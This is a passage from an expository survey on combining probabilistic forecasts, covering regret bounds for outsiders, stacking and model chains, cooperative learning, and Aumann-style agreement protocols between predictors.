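A list of each expert's past forecasts would help the outsider a great deal, even without the outcomes. A calibrated expert's forecasts average to the prior, so in the original model with independent evidence, the outsider could work out the pooled forecast exactly. When one expert knows more than the other, the outsider can tell which from the lists, because that expert's forecasts are more spread out. But with no restriction on the information structure, the regret is still 1/4.

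### Large crowds

More independent experts might be expected to make the outsider's job easier. They do make the pooled forecast better, since someone who knew the structure and saw enough signals would be almost certain of the outcome. But the outsider falls further behind. Arieli and colleagues prove that with n equally informed, independent experts, every rule has a regret of at least

1/4 − 3√(ln n / n),

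which approaches 1/4 as n grows. In the limit, the outsider can guarantee no more than by ignoring everyone and answering 1/2.

The reason is again the unknown prior. Suppose each expert forecasts either 1/4 or 3/4 in two possible worlds. In World A the prior is 0.5, and 75% of experts forecast 3/4 if the event is going to happen. In World B the prior is 0.7, and 96% forecast 3/4 if the event is going to happen and 75% if it isn't. An outsider who sees 75% of a huge crowd forecasting 3/4 can't tell whether the event is nearly certain to happen, as in World A, or nearly certain not to, as in World B.

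If the adversary picks World A with probability 3/8 and World B with probability 5/8, this ambiguous crowd appears 3/8 of the time, and when it does, the two explanations are equally likely. That alone makes the regret about 0.094. Adding a long chain of more worlds, each easy to confuse with the next, pushes the regret towards 1/4.

The theorem is less damaging to ordinary polls than it sounds. The formula is negative for crowds smaller than about 1,000, so it rules nothing out for them, and it reaches only about 0.16 for 10,000 experts. It also describes a world chosen by an adversary, which may be nothing like the typical case.

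### Overlapping evidence

In practice, evidence usually overlaps to an unknown degree. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, study how well an outsider can combine forecasts when the experts' signals are substitutes. They measure a rule by how much of the pooled forecast's improvement over the prior it achieves. Following one of k experts at random achieves at least 1/k of that improvement.

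The ordinary definition of substitutes guarantees nothing more than this. In the counterexample, there are k experts. A dealer draws a number r at random from 1 to k, announces it, and splits a secret among the experts so that any r of them could work out the outcome together, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. On average, each additional expert adds exactly 1/k of the total value, so the signals barely qualify as substitutes. Yet the forecasts reveal the outcome only when r = 1.

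Neyman and Roughgarden therefore use a stricter condition, *projective substitutes*. It requires that revealing one more signal to two groups of experts never makes one group worse at predicting the other's forecast. The table shows the share each method guarantees under this condition.

| Experts | Random expert | Average | Limit for any rule without the prior | Average, extremized away from a known prior |
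|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

Without knowing the prior, averaging gives close to the best possible guarantee, and knowing the prior improves it. For large groups, the recommended amount of extremizing moves the average to about 1.73 times its original distance from the prior. The guarantees weaken as the group grows because the benchmark uses everyone's evidence, which may hardly overlap.

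De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, consider someone who sees a signal from each source and understands each source on its own, but doesn't know how the sources are correlated. If there are two possible states and two possible actions, the strategy with the best worst-case result is to use the best source and ignore the rest.

In their example, Covid and flu are equally common, and a treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. Treating everyone with a cough is worth (0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20)/2 = 8.5 per patient. Treating everyone without a fever is worth 6.5.

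A doctor could instead treat anyone who has a cough or lacks a fever. This rule is worth 8.75 if the symptoms are independent within each disease, but it could be worth anywhere from 7.5 to 10 depending on the correlation, so the cough rule has the better guarantee. Under some correlations that fit the known rates, fever wouldn't change the right decision even for a doctor who knew the correlation.

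The result depends on having only two actions. If there is a second treatment with the payoffs reversed, the best strategy uses cough to decide on the Covid treatment and fever to decide on the flu treatment. This guarantees a payoff of 17, while using either symptom alone guarantees 15. Ignoring a source makes sense here only when another source is better for the same choice.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

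Forecasts are often used to make yes-or-no decisions, and it is then natural to count correct answers instead of measuring squared error. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that safe combination is almost impossible under this measure. They consider n calibrated agents and a fixed rule that turns their n forecasts into a yes or a no. Each agent alone would answer yes when their forecast is above 1/2. A rule is *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent.

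By the theorem, every reliable rule always follows the same agent when all the forecasts are strictly between 0 and 1. If that agent's forecast is exactly 1/2, the rule must give the same answer every time. Averaging and rounding, majority vote, and following the most confident agent are therefore not reliable.

A small example with two calibrated forecasters, Alice and Bob, shows how averaging can fail. Of ten patients, two are healthy and eight are ill. Alice can't tell the two healthy patients from seven of the ill ones, so she gives each of those nine a 7/9 chance of being ill, and she is certain the tenth is ill. Bob can't tell the two healthy patients from that tenth patient, so he gives each of those three a 1/3 chance of being ill, and he is certain the other seven are ill.

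For the healthy patients, the average is 5/9, which rounds to "ill". Averaging therefore classifies all ten patients as ill and is right about eight. Alice is also right about eight, and Bob is right about nine. If we add ten more patients with Alice's and Bob's roles reversed, Alice and Bob are each right about 17 of the 20, but averaging is right about only 16. The two forecasts together contain enough information for a perfect score, since 7/9 and 1/3 occur together only for healthy patients. But an outsider can't know that, and in another setting the same pair could mean "ill".

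The general proof uses the same construction. A rule that doesn't always follow one agent must overrule each agent at some set of forecasts. For each agent, one can build a setting where those forecasts occur only on cases that the rule gets wrong. Each agent stays calibrated because it confuses these cases with a separate group that has the opposite outcome, and it sees all the other cases clearly. The rule is then no more accurate than any agent and strictly less accurate than the one it overruled. Merging the settings for all the agents makes the rule less accurate than every agent.

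The theorem covers only deterministic rules. Picking an agent at random is reliable, because the expected accuracy is the average of the agents' accuracies. The theorem also makes an exception for certainty. A calibrated agent who forecasts exactly 0 or 1 is always right, so one agent can safely make the decisions while the other overrides only those it is certain are wrong. A forecast of 0.95 isn't enough to justify an override, because such forecasts may be far from calibrated on the cases where the agents disagree.

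The result also depends on scoring by the number of correct answers. Under squared error, averaging always does at least as well as the worst agent. On the same 20 patients, averaging has a squared error of 0.081, while Alice and Bob each have 0.111.

### Asking one more question

Much of this difficulty disappears if the outsider can ask one more question. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

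To see why this works, let q₁ be the share of people who answer yes when yes is correct, and q₀ the smaller share who answer yes when no is correct. Someone who thinks yes has probability f expects a share of

f q₁ + (1 − f) q₀,

which lies between q₀ and q₁. In a large crowd, the actual share will be close to either q₁ or q₀. If yes is correct, it is therefore higher than people predicted, and if no is correct, it is lower.

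The method can separate the two worlds that looked identical above. Count a forecast of 3/4 as a yes, and suppose that 75% of the crowd says yes:

| | World A (prior 0.5) | World B (prior 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes predicted by those who say yes | 63% | 91% |
| Share of yes predicted by those who say no | 38% | 80% |
| Average prediction | 56% | 88% |
| Actual share | 75% | 75% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Yes | No |

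In a well-known real example, people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). PsyPost reports that almost everyone expected other people to say yes, but significantly fewer people actually said it, so "no" was surprisingly popular.

The researchers tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote, and 24.2% and 22.2% fewer than two methods that use people's stated confidence. This is a useful gain from one extra question, but the method still made nearly four-fifths as many errors as the majority vote. The proof assumes a large crowd whose members share a prior and know how answers vary with the truth, which is only roughly true of real people.

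Kong (2024), in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, measures how much a similar question reduces regret. Each expert gives a forecast and also says what forecast they expect from the other expert. Suppose one expert knows more than the other. If the first forecasts 70% and expects the second to forecast 30%, while the second forecasts 30% and expects the first to do the same, then the first is better informed, because only she correctly predicted the other's forecast. The outsider can use her forecast, which reduces the regret from 0.0225 to zero.

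For two experts with independent evidence, the lowest possible regret falls to between 0.00144 and 0.00255, roughly a tenth of what it was. Asking experts what they expect their peers to forecast helps because the answers reveal the prior. In World A, experts who forecast 0.25 and 0.75 expect their peers to forecast 0.44 and 0.56 on average. In World B, they expect 0.65 and 0.71. If we plot expectations against forecasts and draw a line through each world's two points, the prior is where the expectation equals the forecast, at 0.5 in World A and 0.7 in World B. For a given information structure, the regret therefore goes to zero as the crowd grows.

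Kong also considers asking each expert what they expect the other to expect, and so on. When the experts have independent evidence, the answers approach the prior and the regret approaches zero. In the parity example, though, each expert forecasts 1/2, expects the other to forecast 1/2, and answers 1/2 to every further question.

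## How do stacking and chains of models combine different features?

A record of past forecasts and outcomes lets us learn how to combine predictors, instead of guarding against the worst case. The standard method is *stacking*, which Wolpert introduced in *Stacked Generalization* (1992). Several first-level models predict the outcome, perhaps from different features. A second-level model, the *combiner*, then predicts the outcome from their predictions. The procedure is:

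1. Set aside a tenth of the past cases, fit every first-level model on the rest, and record its predictions for the cases set aside.
2. Do the same with each of the other tenths, until every past case has a prediction from a version of each model that never had access to that case.
3. Fit the combiner to predict the outcomes from these held-out predictions.
4. Refit the first-level models on all the past cases. For a new case, feed their predictions to the combiner.

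The second step matters because a model can make perfect predictions on the cases it was fitted to and still be useless on new ones. A look-up table that memorizes every past case has no error on those cases, so a combiner fitted to its predictions for them would give it all the weight.

Take the earlier example of two independent tests that are each right 80% of the time, with a prior of 1/2. Alice reports a and Bob reports b, each either 0.8 or 0.2. Fitting a line to a long record of their reports and the outcomes by least squares gives

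1/2 + 0.735(a − 1/2) + 0.735(b − 1/2),

which is exactly the pooled forecast. The two weights add up to 1.47, so the combiner extremizes, and it has learned how much to do so from the record. If Alice and Bob had been reading the same test, the weights would have added up to 1. Nobody has to know in advance which case applies. But if Bob starts copying Alice after the combiner has been fitted, it will keep turning two reports of 0.8 into 0.94 until someone refits it.

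Before stacking, the usual approach was to test the models on held-out cases and keep the one with the lowest error. Wolpert calls this "winner-takes-all" and shows it is a special case of stacking, in which one model gets a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. As he acknowledges, stacking isn't guaranteed to do better with limited data, and sometimes a single model will beat it.

The combiner's results also depend on what the first-level models pass to it. In *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, Ting and Witten got the best results on classification tasks when the combiner received both the models' answers and their confidence, which distinguishes a "yes" with a probability of 0.51 from one with a probability of 0.99.

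### Keeping the weights under control

First-level models often make very similar predictions because they share a target. Least squares can then give them large weights that nearly cancel on past cases, such as 5 for the first model and −4 for the second. If both models forecast 0.6, the combined forecast is also 0.6, but if the first forecasts 0.65 and the second 0.55, it is 1.05, which is not a valid probability.

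A common remedy, dating from 1996, is to fit the weights by least squares but not let any of them fall below zero. This occasionally rules out the best answer. Take the earlier case of two unbiased forecasters whose errors have correlation r and standard deviations s and ks. If the weights must add up to 1, the best weight for the weaker forecaster is

(1 − rk)/(1 + k² − 2rk),

which is negative when rk is above 1. At r = 0.77, this happens once the weaker forecaster's typical error is more than 30% larger than the stronger one's. The weaker forecast is then useful mainly as a clue to the error that both share, and subtracting some of it helps. But the gain is small. If the weaker forecaster's typical error is 50% larger, the negative weight reduces the variance of the error by less than 3%, so forbidding it costs little.

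Some versions of stacking also force the weights to add up to 1. This is riskier with probabilities because it stops the combiner from extremizing. In the example of the two tests, it would produce the plain average.

The *super learner* is a form of stacking from biostatistics. Its user chooses a library of models and a family of ways to combine them, and the method selects the combination with the best held-out performance. As the number of past cases grows, this combination is guaranteed to do as well as the one chosen by an oracle who knew every combination's true error, provided that the cases are independent and new ones resemble old ones. The oracle is less powerful than the omniscient expert behind the pooled forecast, because it can only choose among combinations of the library's predictions. If those predictions have lost some of the evidence, combining them is not guaranteed to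 recover it.

### Adjusting weights as outcomes arrive

Online methods need no batch of past cases. They start with equal weights and update them after each outcome. In the simplest version, the combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. We then multiply each expert's weight by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.

With N experts, the probability that this method gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the experts' probabilities for it, so it is at least 1/N of the best expert's. The method's total logarithmic score is the logarithm of that probability, so it is never more than ln N below the best expert's. For ten experts, the gap is at most about 2.3, however many cases there are. This holds regardless of where the outcomes come from, and a similar bound holds for squared error.

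This guarantee is strong, but its benchmark is weak. It does not ensure that the method beats the best single expert, which is the purpose of pooling different evidence. In the example with two independent tests, online weighting eventually does worse than a plain average. Whenever the tests disagree, the weight of the correct test quadruples relative to the other. Since each test is equally likely to be right, the ratio of the weights drifts at random. After many cases, one test usually has nearly all the weight, so the method discards the other test's evidence.

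| Method, with two independent 80% tests | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One test alone | 0.160 |
| Online weighting, in the long run | 0.160 |
| Plain average | 0.131 |
| Stacking, with a long record | 0.118 |
| Pooled forecast | 0.118 |

Other online methods aim to predict nearly as well as the best fixed weighting of the experts, which makes them more like stacking. They still receive only the experts' forecasts.

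### Early and late fusion

When one organization holds all the features, it can combine either the features or the predictions. *Cooperative Learning for Multiview Analysis* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes these two usual choices for medical data, where researchers may have several kinds of measurement from the same patients. *Early fusion* puts all the measurements into one table and fits one model. *Late fusion* fits a separate model to each kind of measurement and then combines the predictions, so stacking is a form of late fusion.

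Early fusion can find relationships between different kinds of features, but it requires fitting a larger model to the same number of patients. Late fusion keeps each model smaller and allows a suitable method for each kind of data, such as a neural network for images and a linear model for blood tests. It also works when data owners can share predictions but not records.

Cooperative learning lies between the two. It predicts y with a sum f + g, where f uses the first kind of data and g the second, and chooses both functions to minimize the average of

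(y − f − g)² + ρ(f − g)².

The second term penalizes disagreement, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. For a given g, the best f is the best prediction, from the first kind of data, of

(y − (1 − ρ)g)/(1 + ρ).

At ρ = 0, f predicts whatever g leaves unexplained, and g predicts whatever f leaves unexplained. This is early fusion when the functions are linear. At ρ = 1, g drops out of the formula, so each function is half of what a separate model would predict. Their sum is then the average of two separate models, which is a simple form of late fusion. ρ is chosen by testing on held-out cases, and values above 1 sometimes work best.

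The penalty helps when both kinds of data are noisy measurements of the same underlying thing, because a pattern that appears in only one is then more likely to be noise. Ding and colleagues prove that a small penalty reduces the error in a simple model of this kind, and their simulations show the largest gains when the two kinds of data are correlated and both are informative. When the two were uncorrelated and only one was informative, the basic method did worse than a model fitted to the informative data alone.

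They also tried to predict when 53 pregnant women would go into labor, from 1,322 proteins and 3,529 metabolites (small molecules produced by the body's chemistry) in their blood. They fitted the models on 40 women, tested them on the other 13, and repeated this with ten random splits.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins only | 476 | 21.8 |
| Metabolites only | 381 | 19.5 |
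| Early fusion | 406 | 20.2 |
| Late fusion | 493 | 22.2 |
| Cooperative learning | 336 | 18.3 |

Early and late fusion both did worse than using metabolites alone, so adding informative data can hurt when there are few cases. The ranking is tentative because the ten test sets were small and drew on the same 53 women. The average ρ was 0.9, close to the setting that averages two separate models. Late fusion did much worse with weights fitted to 40 women, perhaps because 40 cases were too few to fit them well.

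### What finished predictions leave out

Late fusion has a more basic problem, which no amount of data fixes. Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, give a very small example. Let x₁ and y be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x₂ = y − x₁.

Anyone who has both features can predict y exactly, as x₁ + x₂.

Now fit a separate model to each feature. Since x₁ is independent of y, the first model always predicts 0. The second feature is half signal and half noise, so the second model's best prediction is x₂/2, with an error of

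y − x₂/2 = (y + x₁)/2,

whose mean square is 1/2. A combiner that receives 0 and x₂/2 can't improve on this, however flexible it is and however long its record. The first model has dropped x₁, because x₁ is useless alone, and its prediction carries no trace of it.

The two features are complements, since learning x₁ first does not reduce the squared error, but learning it after x₂ reduces it by 1/2. Cooperative learning's penalty therefore increases the error here. With unlimited data, the error is 0 at ρ = 0, about 0.47 at ρ = 1/2 and 0.625 at ρ = 1, where it is higher than with the second model alone. Held-out testing would select ρ = 0, but that requires someone who can fit both functions together.

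A third model solves the problem without anyone having to hold both features. Give it x₁ again, together with the second model's prediction m = x₂/2. It can now fit

x₁ + 2m = x₁ + x₂ = y,

with no error. The feature was worthless when the first model used it, but it is correlated with the second model's error, (y + x₁)/2, so it has become useful. Starting with x₂ would have saved a step, because the model with x₁ could then have finished the job. Wolpert's original definition of stacking already allows for this, since his combiner may receive the original inputs as well as the first-level predictions.

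The parity example is harder than the x₂ example, where one feature was informative enough to start the process. With parity, a model that sees only one bit predicts 1/2, and so does every later model that receives that prediction and one of the bits.

### Why long chains work

Kearns and colleagues extend the idea to networks of models. Each model has its own subset of the features and receives the predictions of one or more earlier models, its *parents*. It fits a linear prediction of y from these inputs by least squares and passes on only that prediction. Predictions move only forward, unlike in the two-way exchanges of the next section. The benchmark is the best linear prediction from all the features, which for normally distributed variables is also the pooled forecast. A model's *excess error* is its mean squared error minus the benchmark's.

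Suppose every M consecutive models in a chain together cover all the features. The argument that the last model's excess error becomes small as the chain gets longer has four steps.

First, the error never rises along the chain, because any model could simply copy its parent's prediction.

Second, a fall in error means a change in prediction, by exactly the same amount. Least squares leaves an error that is uncorrelated with every input, and the parent's prediction is one of the inputs. So if fᵢ is the prediction of model i,

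mean of (fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁)² = (error of model i − 1) − (error of model i).

In the three-model example, the errors are 1, 1/2 and 0, and the mean squared change in the prediction is 1/2 at each step.

Third, the error can't fall by more than its starting value. If we cut a chain of D models into D/M blocks of M models each, at least one block accounts for at most M/D of the total fall. In a long chain this is very little, so the predictions in that block are all nearly the same.

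Fourth, each model's error is uncorrelated with its own features. All the models in the block make nearly the same prediction, so they have nearly the same error. That error must be almost uncorrelated with every feature, because together the models have all the features. A linear prediction whose error is uncorrelated with every feature is the best one possible, so this block is already close to the benchmark, and later models can only be closer.

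After accounting for the approximations, the excess error is at most a constant times M/√D, where the constant depends on the size of the features and of the benchmark's coefficients.

The result also covers nonlinear models. Kearns and colleagues let each model build decision trees or neural networks from its own features, as long as it combines them with its parents' predictions by least squares. The benchmark is then a sum of functions, each using the features of a single model. That excludes parity, which can't be written as a sum of one function of the first bit and another of the second.

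### Width is no substitute for depth

A larger example shows why the chain has to be long. Let z₁, …, z_k be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, let y = z_k, and let the features be

x₁ = z₁ and xᵢ = zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁ for i = 2, …, k.

The features add up to y, so the benchmark has no error. The example above is the case k = 2. Only x_k is correlated with y, but x_{k−1} becomes useful once some model has used x_k, then x_{k−2} becomes useful, and so on.

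Someone with only the last m features knows the differences between m + 1 of the z's, but not their overall level. Their best prediction of y is the distance of z_k from the average of those m + 1 variables, and the error is that average, which has variance 1/(m + 1). Since each step can add only one more useful feature, a network whose longest path has D models has an error variance of at least 1/(D + 1). This holds for any number and arrangement of models, provided each model has one feature and there are more than D features in all.

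In stacking, many first-level models feed one combiner, so the depth is only 2. If the combiner also has a feature of its own, the bound implies that its error is at least 1/3, even with a million first-level models. If it has only the first-level models' predictions, the error is 1/2, because every first-level model except the one with x_k predicts 0.

The order of the features matters too. The least helpful order gives the models in a chain x₁, x₂, …, x_k in turn, over and over, because each pass through the features brings in only one more of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that the error after p passes is at least 1/(p + 1), for p below k, but their simulations suggested a slower decline. Pal (2026), in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Networked Information Aggregation*, confirmed this by proving that the error is at least 1/(36√p), which is much larger than 1/(p + 1) when p is large. Halving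 an error that falls as 1/√p takes four times as many passes.

Chains usually do better on real data. Kearns and colleagues built chains of 50 linear models to predict the quality of 4,898 wines from 11 features and the energy use of household appliances from 26. Each model received a random 10% to 50% of the features. On the wine data, the chains quickly matched a single linear model with all the features, even when each model had only about one feature. The same happened on the appliance data, except when each model had 10% of the features. In that case, the expected number of unused features falls below one only after about 31 models, so a chain of 50 is too short for a full second pass through the features.

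The same experiments tested trees of 50 models. When predictions flowed from the root to the branches, a model's accuracy depended on its depth, as the theory implies. It depended instead on the number of models feeding into it when predictions flowed from the leaves to the root. So width helps in practice, presumably because most features in these datasets are informative on their own. Chains of small neural networks beat the best linear model, though the error sometimes rose from one network to the next because training doesn't always find the best fit.

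### How fast the error falls

The M/√D guarantee is too pessimistic for long chains. *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, September 2026) gives the correct worst-case rate. The excess error can stay above a fixed constant until the chain has about M² models, then falls in proportion to M²/D. With M = 10 and D = 10,000, ignoring constants, the old formula gives 0.1 and the new one 0.01.

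The improvement comes from applying the earlier argument repeatedly. The original proof spreads the starting error over the whole chain to find a block where little changes. But the error is already smaller by the halfway point, so there is less to spread over the second half, and some block there must change even less. That gives a better bound for the end of the chain, which we can use as the halfway bound for a chain twice as long.

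Bateni and colleagues show that no better guarantee is possible by constructing features that are almost copies of each other. Each has the same large component and a small extra one, and the outcome depends on the small ones. The feature changes so little from one model to the next that each model can remove only a tiny share of the remaining error. The constant in this lower bound is only about 0.00008, for features with a variance of at most 2. So the theorem shows how the worst case scales, but not that a chain shorter than M² will have an error large enough to matter.

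For any fixed distribution of the features and outcome, the excess error shrinks geometrically, because every further M models multiply it by at most some number q below 1. If q is 0.9, 22 blocks of M models cut the excess error to a tenth. This is consistent with the slower worst-case rate because q depends on the distribution and can be as close to 1 as we like. For any given depth, there is some distribution on which the chain has barely improved. The same rates hold for yes-or-no outcomes under the logarithmic score, if the models pass on log odds.

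### Keeping earlier predictions

So far, the order of the features and the shape of the network have been given. In *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) ask how well a designer could do by choosing both, when each model has one feature and a limited number of parents.

The example with k = 3 shows what the number of parents changes. Give the first model x₃, so that it predicts f₁ = x₃/2, with an error of 1/2. The second has x₂ and receives f₁. It predicts f₂ = (2x₃ + x₂)/3, with an error of 1/3. The third has x₁. If it receives only f₂, its error is 1/5, because f₂ mixes x₃ and x₂ in a ratio of two to one and the third model can't undo the mixture. If it receives f₁ as well, it can fit

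x₁ + 3f₂ − 2f₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = y,

and the error is zero.

In this case, a single chain could also have reached zero by giving x₃ to a fourth model. But with three or more features and one parent per model, no fixed chain length gives the exact benchmark for every distribution, even if the designer knows the distribution and chooses the best order. A good strategy is to give each new model the feature most correlated with the remaining error, relative to the feature's size. On a suitable scale, each model then reduces an excess error of e to at most e − e², so the excess error is at most 1/(D + 1) after D models. No strategy can guarantee a rate faster than 1/D.

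Two parents are enough to recover the benchmark exactly, but the construction is far too large to use because it replaces some single models with networks that run every small two-parent design in parallel. With three parents, the network is small enough to be practical. A designer who knows the distribution of d features needs a depth of at most d and at most 1 + d(d − 1)/2 models, which for ten features is a depth of 10 and 46 models. A designer who must fix the network before knowing anything about the data can still guarantee an exact result with at most 4d² models and a depth that grows as d log d.

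If each model can have at most a fixed number of parents, the number of models needed to replace one regression on all d features has to grow with d². The best linear prediction depends on the correlation between every pair of features, and there are d(d − 1)/2 pairs. A model with p parents can capture at most p(p + 1)/2 independent facts about those correlations.

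## How do predictors reach agreement by exchanging forecasts?

In a chain of models, each model predicts once and passes its prediction forward. In an *agreement protocol*, the parties take turns forecasting the same outcome, each revising its forecast in response to the other's, and stop when their forecasts nearly match.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann began the theory in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), where he proved that if two people share a prior and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. Their evidence can be completely different, and neither has to reveal it.

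A fact is *common knowledge* between Alice and Bob if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

The short proof starts with a list of every possible state of the world. Alice's evidence sorts the states into groups. She can tell which group the true state is in, but she can't tell the states within a group apart. Bob's evidence sorts the same states into different groups. Let S be the set containing the true state, every state that Alice or Bob can't distinguish from it, every state that either can't distinguish from those, and so on until there are no new states to add. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state in S.

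S is made up of whole groups of Alice's, and also of whole groups of Bob's. If Alice's forecast a is common knowledge, she must forecast a in each of her groups inside S. The probability of the event given S is a weighted average of those forecasts, so it is a. By the same reasoning, if Bob's forecast b is also common knowledge, that probability is b, so a = b.

Alice and Bob can know each other's forecasts and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample there are four equally likely states, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. If the true state is 1, Alice forecasts 1/2 and Bob forecasts 1/3, and each can work out the other's forecast. But Bob can't rule out state 3. In that state, Alice couldn't rule out state 4, where Bob would be certain of the event. So Bob doesn't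 know that Alice knows his forecast, and they can go on disagreeing until they speak.

### Talking until the forecasts match

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, studied what happens when they do speak. Alice and Bob announce their forecasts in turn, and each works out what the other must have seen. In Aumann's example, with state 1 true, the conversation is:

| Speaker | Forecast | What the listener learns |
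|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say this in every state |
| Bob | 1/3 | The state is not 4, or he would have said 1 |
| Alice | 1/2 | The state is not 3, or she would now have said 0 |
| Bob | 1/2 | Nothing more |

Alice gives the same number twice, but only the second one changes Bob's mind. It tells him that his 1/3 didn't move her.

With finitely many groups, exchanging forecasts always ends in agreement. Every informative message splits a group, which can happen only finitely many times. Once the messages stop being informative, the forecasts are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

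Predictors may take many steps to agree, and their forecasts may give no sign of how many remain. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis can construct a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting forecasts for n − 1 steps and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that any finite exchange of forecasts could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians, provided that whenever one party forecasts 0 or 1, the other immediately agrees.

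Their construction works backwards from the final forecasts. Suppose that both parties would say 3/4, but there is also an extra state in which the event doesn't happen. This state has twice the weight of all the others combined, and Alice could recognize it but Bob couldn't. Bob now opens with 1/4. Alice would reply 0 in the extra state, so when she replies 3/4, Bob rules that state out and moves to 3/4. Adding more such states produces stranger conversations, such as one in which both parties say 1/4 twice and then jump to 3/4. So we can't conclude from a transcript of forecasts alone that the speakers were irrational.

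Predictors can also reach the same forecast before they have learned everything they could from each other. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of a coin that lands on its favored side 90% of the time and is equally likely to favor heads or tails. Someone flips it twice, and two people each see one flip, chosen at random, without knowing which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favors heads. When one of them announces this, the other moves to about 94%, since there is an even chance that they saw different flips. They then agree on 94%, but if they pooled their evidence, their forecast would be 90% if they saw the same flip and about 99% if they saw different ones.

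### How many messages it takes

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), set out to test whether honest Bayesians might disagree simply because agreement would take absurdly long. That was his conjecture, and it turned out to be wrong. Suppose we want the two forecasts to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, measured by the common prior. Then at most

1/(δε²)

messages are enough. For forecasts within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of cases, that is 1,000 messages.

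The proof works like the argument for long chains. When Alice announces a and Bob updates to b, using her number and his own evidence, the expected squared error falls by the mean of (b − a)². If a and b differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the error falls by more than δε². The error starts at 1 at most and can't go below 0, which gives the bound. For Bayesians it starts at 1/4 at most, so 250 messages are enough in the example.

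This argument holds however much Alice and Bob know, because having more evidence doesn't give them more error to remove. This is surprising, because if each holds n bits of evidence, estimating an arbitrary function of all of it can require them to exchange on the order of n bits. They can exchange fewer because they only have to agree with each other. In the parity example, they both forecast 1/2 before exchanging any messages.

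The messages can also be as short as two bits. Alice and Bob imagine a listener, Charlie, who shares their prior and hears the whole conversation but has no evidence of his own. Both can calculate Charlie's forecast, so each only has to say whether their own is well above it, well below it or close to it. The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), but the proven limit is much larger, at 3,072/(δε²), or about three million messages in the example. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

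Stating forecasts in turn isn't always an efficient way to agree. Aaronson constructs a case in which Alice and Bob each hold a list of hidden numbers, and the answer depends on products of one number from each list. Whenever Alice's forecast reveals one of her numbers, one of Bob's becomes relevant, and vice versa, so resolving one disagreement creates the next. Stating forecasts in turn then takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while sending deliberately blurred versions of their numbers takes only two short ones.

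### Why people don't converge like this

Real arguments rarely look like these conversations. Aaronson imagines Bob giving a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replying with 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob to 90% on average. His new forecast might be 85% or 95%, but she shouldn't expect him to move only halfway to her forecast, let alone stay near 5%.

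Critics object most to the assumption of a common prior. Without it, predictors may still disagree after sharing all their evidence. Suppose Alice's prior is 0.5, Bob's is 0.2, and both see the same positive result from a test that is right 80% of the time. Alice then forecasts 0.8 and Bob 0.5. They have no evidence left to exchange, and neither has a reason to change their forecast.

Aumann cites Harsanyi's view that people who have had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He concedes that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. Aaronson describes a defense of common priors which says that, whatever experience made two people's priors differ, we can go back to before it happened, when their priors were the same. This defense seems hard to apply to a doctor and a diagnostic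 model, because there was no earlier time when they had the same prior.

Another obstacle is the amount of calculation required. If the state of the world consists of n yes-or-no facts, a Bayesian needs a probability for each of 2ⁿ combinations. Aaronson shows that parties with limited computing power can imitate the conversation by random sampling, in a time that doesn't depend on n but is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is impractical. People have trouble with much simpler problems. The LessWrong review points out that agreeing in Aumann's sense, unlike haggling, requires each party to infer what the other must have seen. A person who hears that someone's forecast is now 70% may have no idea what evidence led to it.

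Aumann's conversation also requires the parties to report their real posteriors and trust each other, and a party who gains from a particular forecast may do neither.

### Calibration in place of Bayesian reasoning

The proof of Aaronson's bound relies on little more than one property of Bayesians: each reply improves on the previous forecast by the squared distance between the two. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) require roughly this property directly and check it against outcomes instead of deriving it from a prior.

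A model and a person forecast the outcomes of a long series of cases, one per day. They receive different features of each case. The model forecasts first, the person responds with a forecast, and they alternate until two consecutive forecasts are within ε of each other. Then both learn the outcome.

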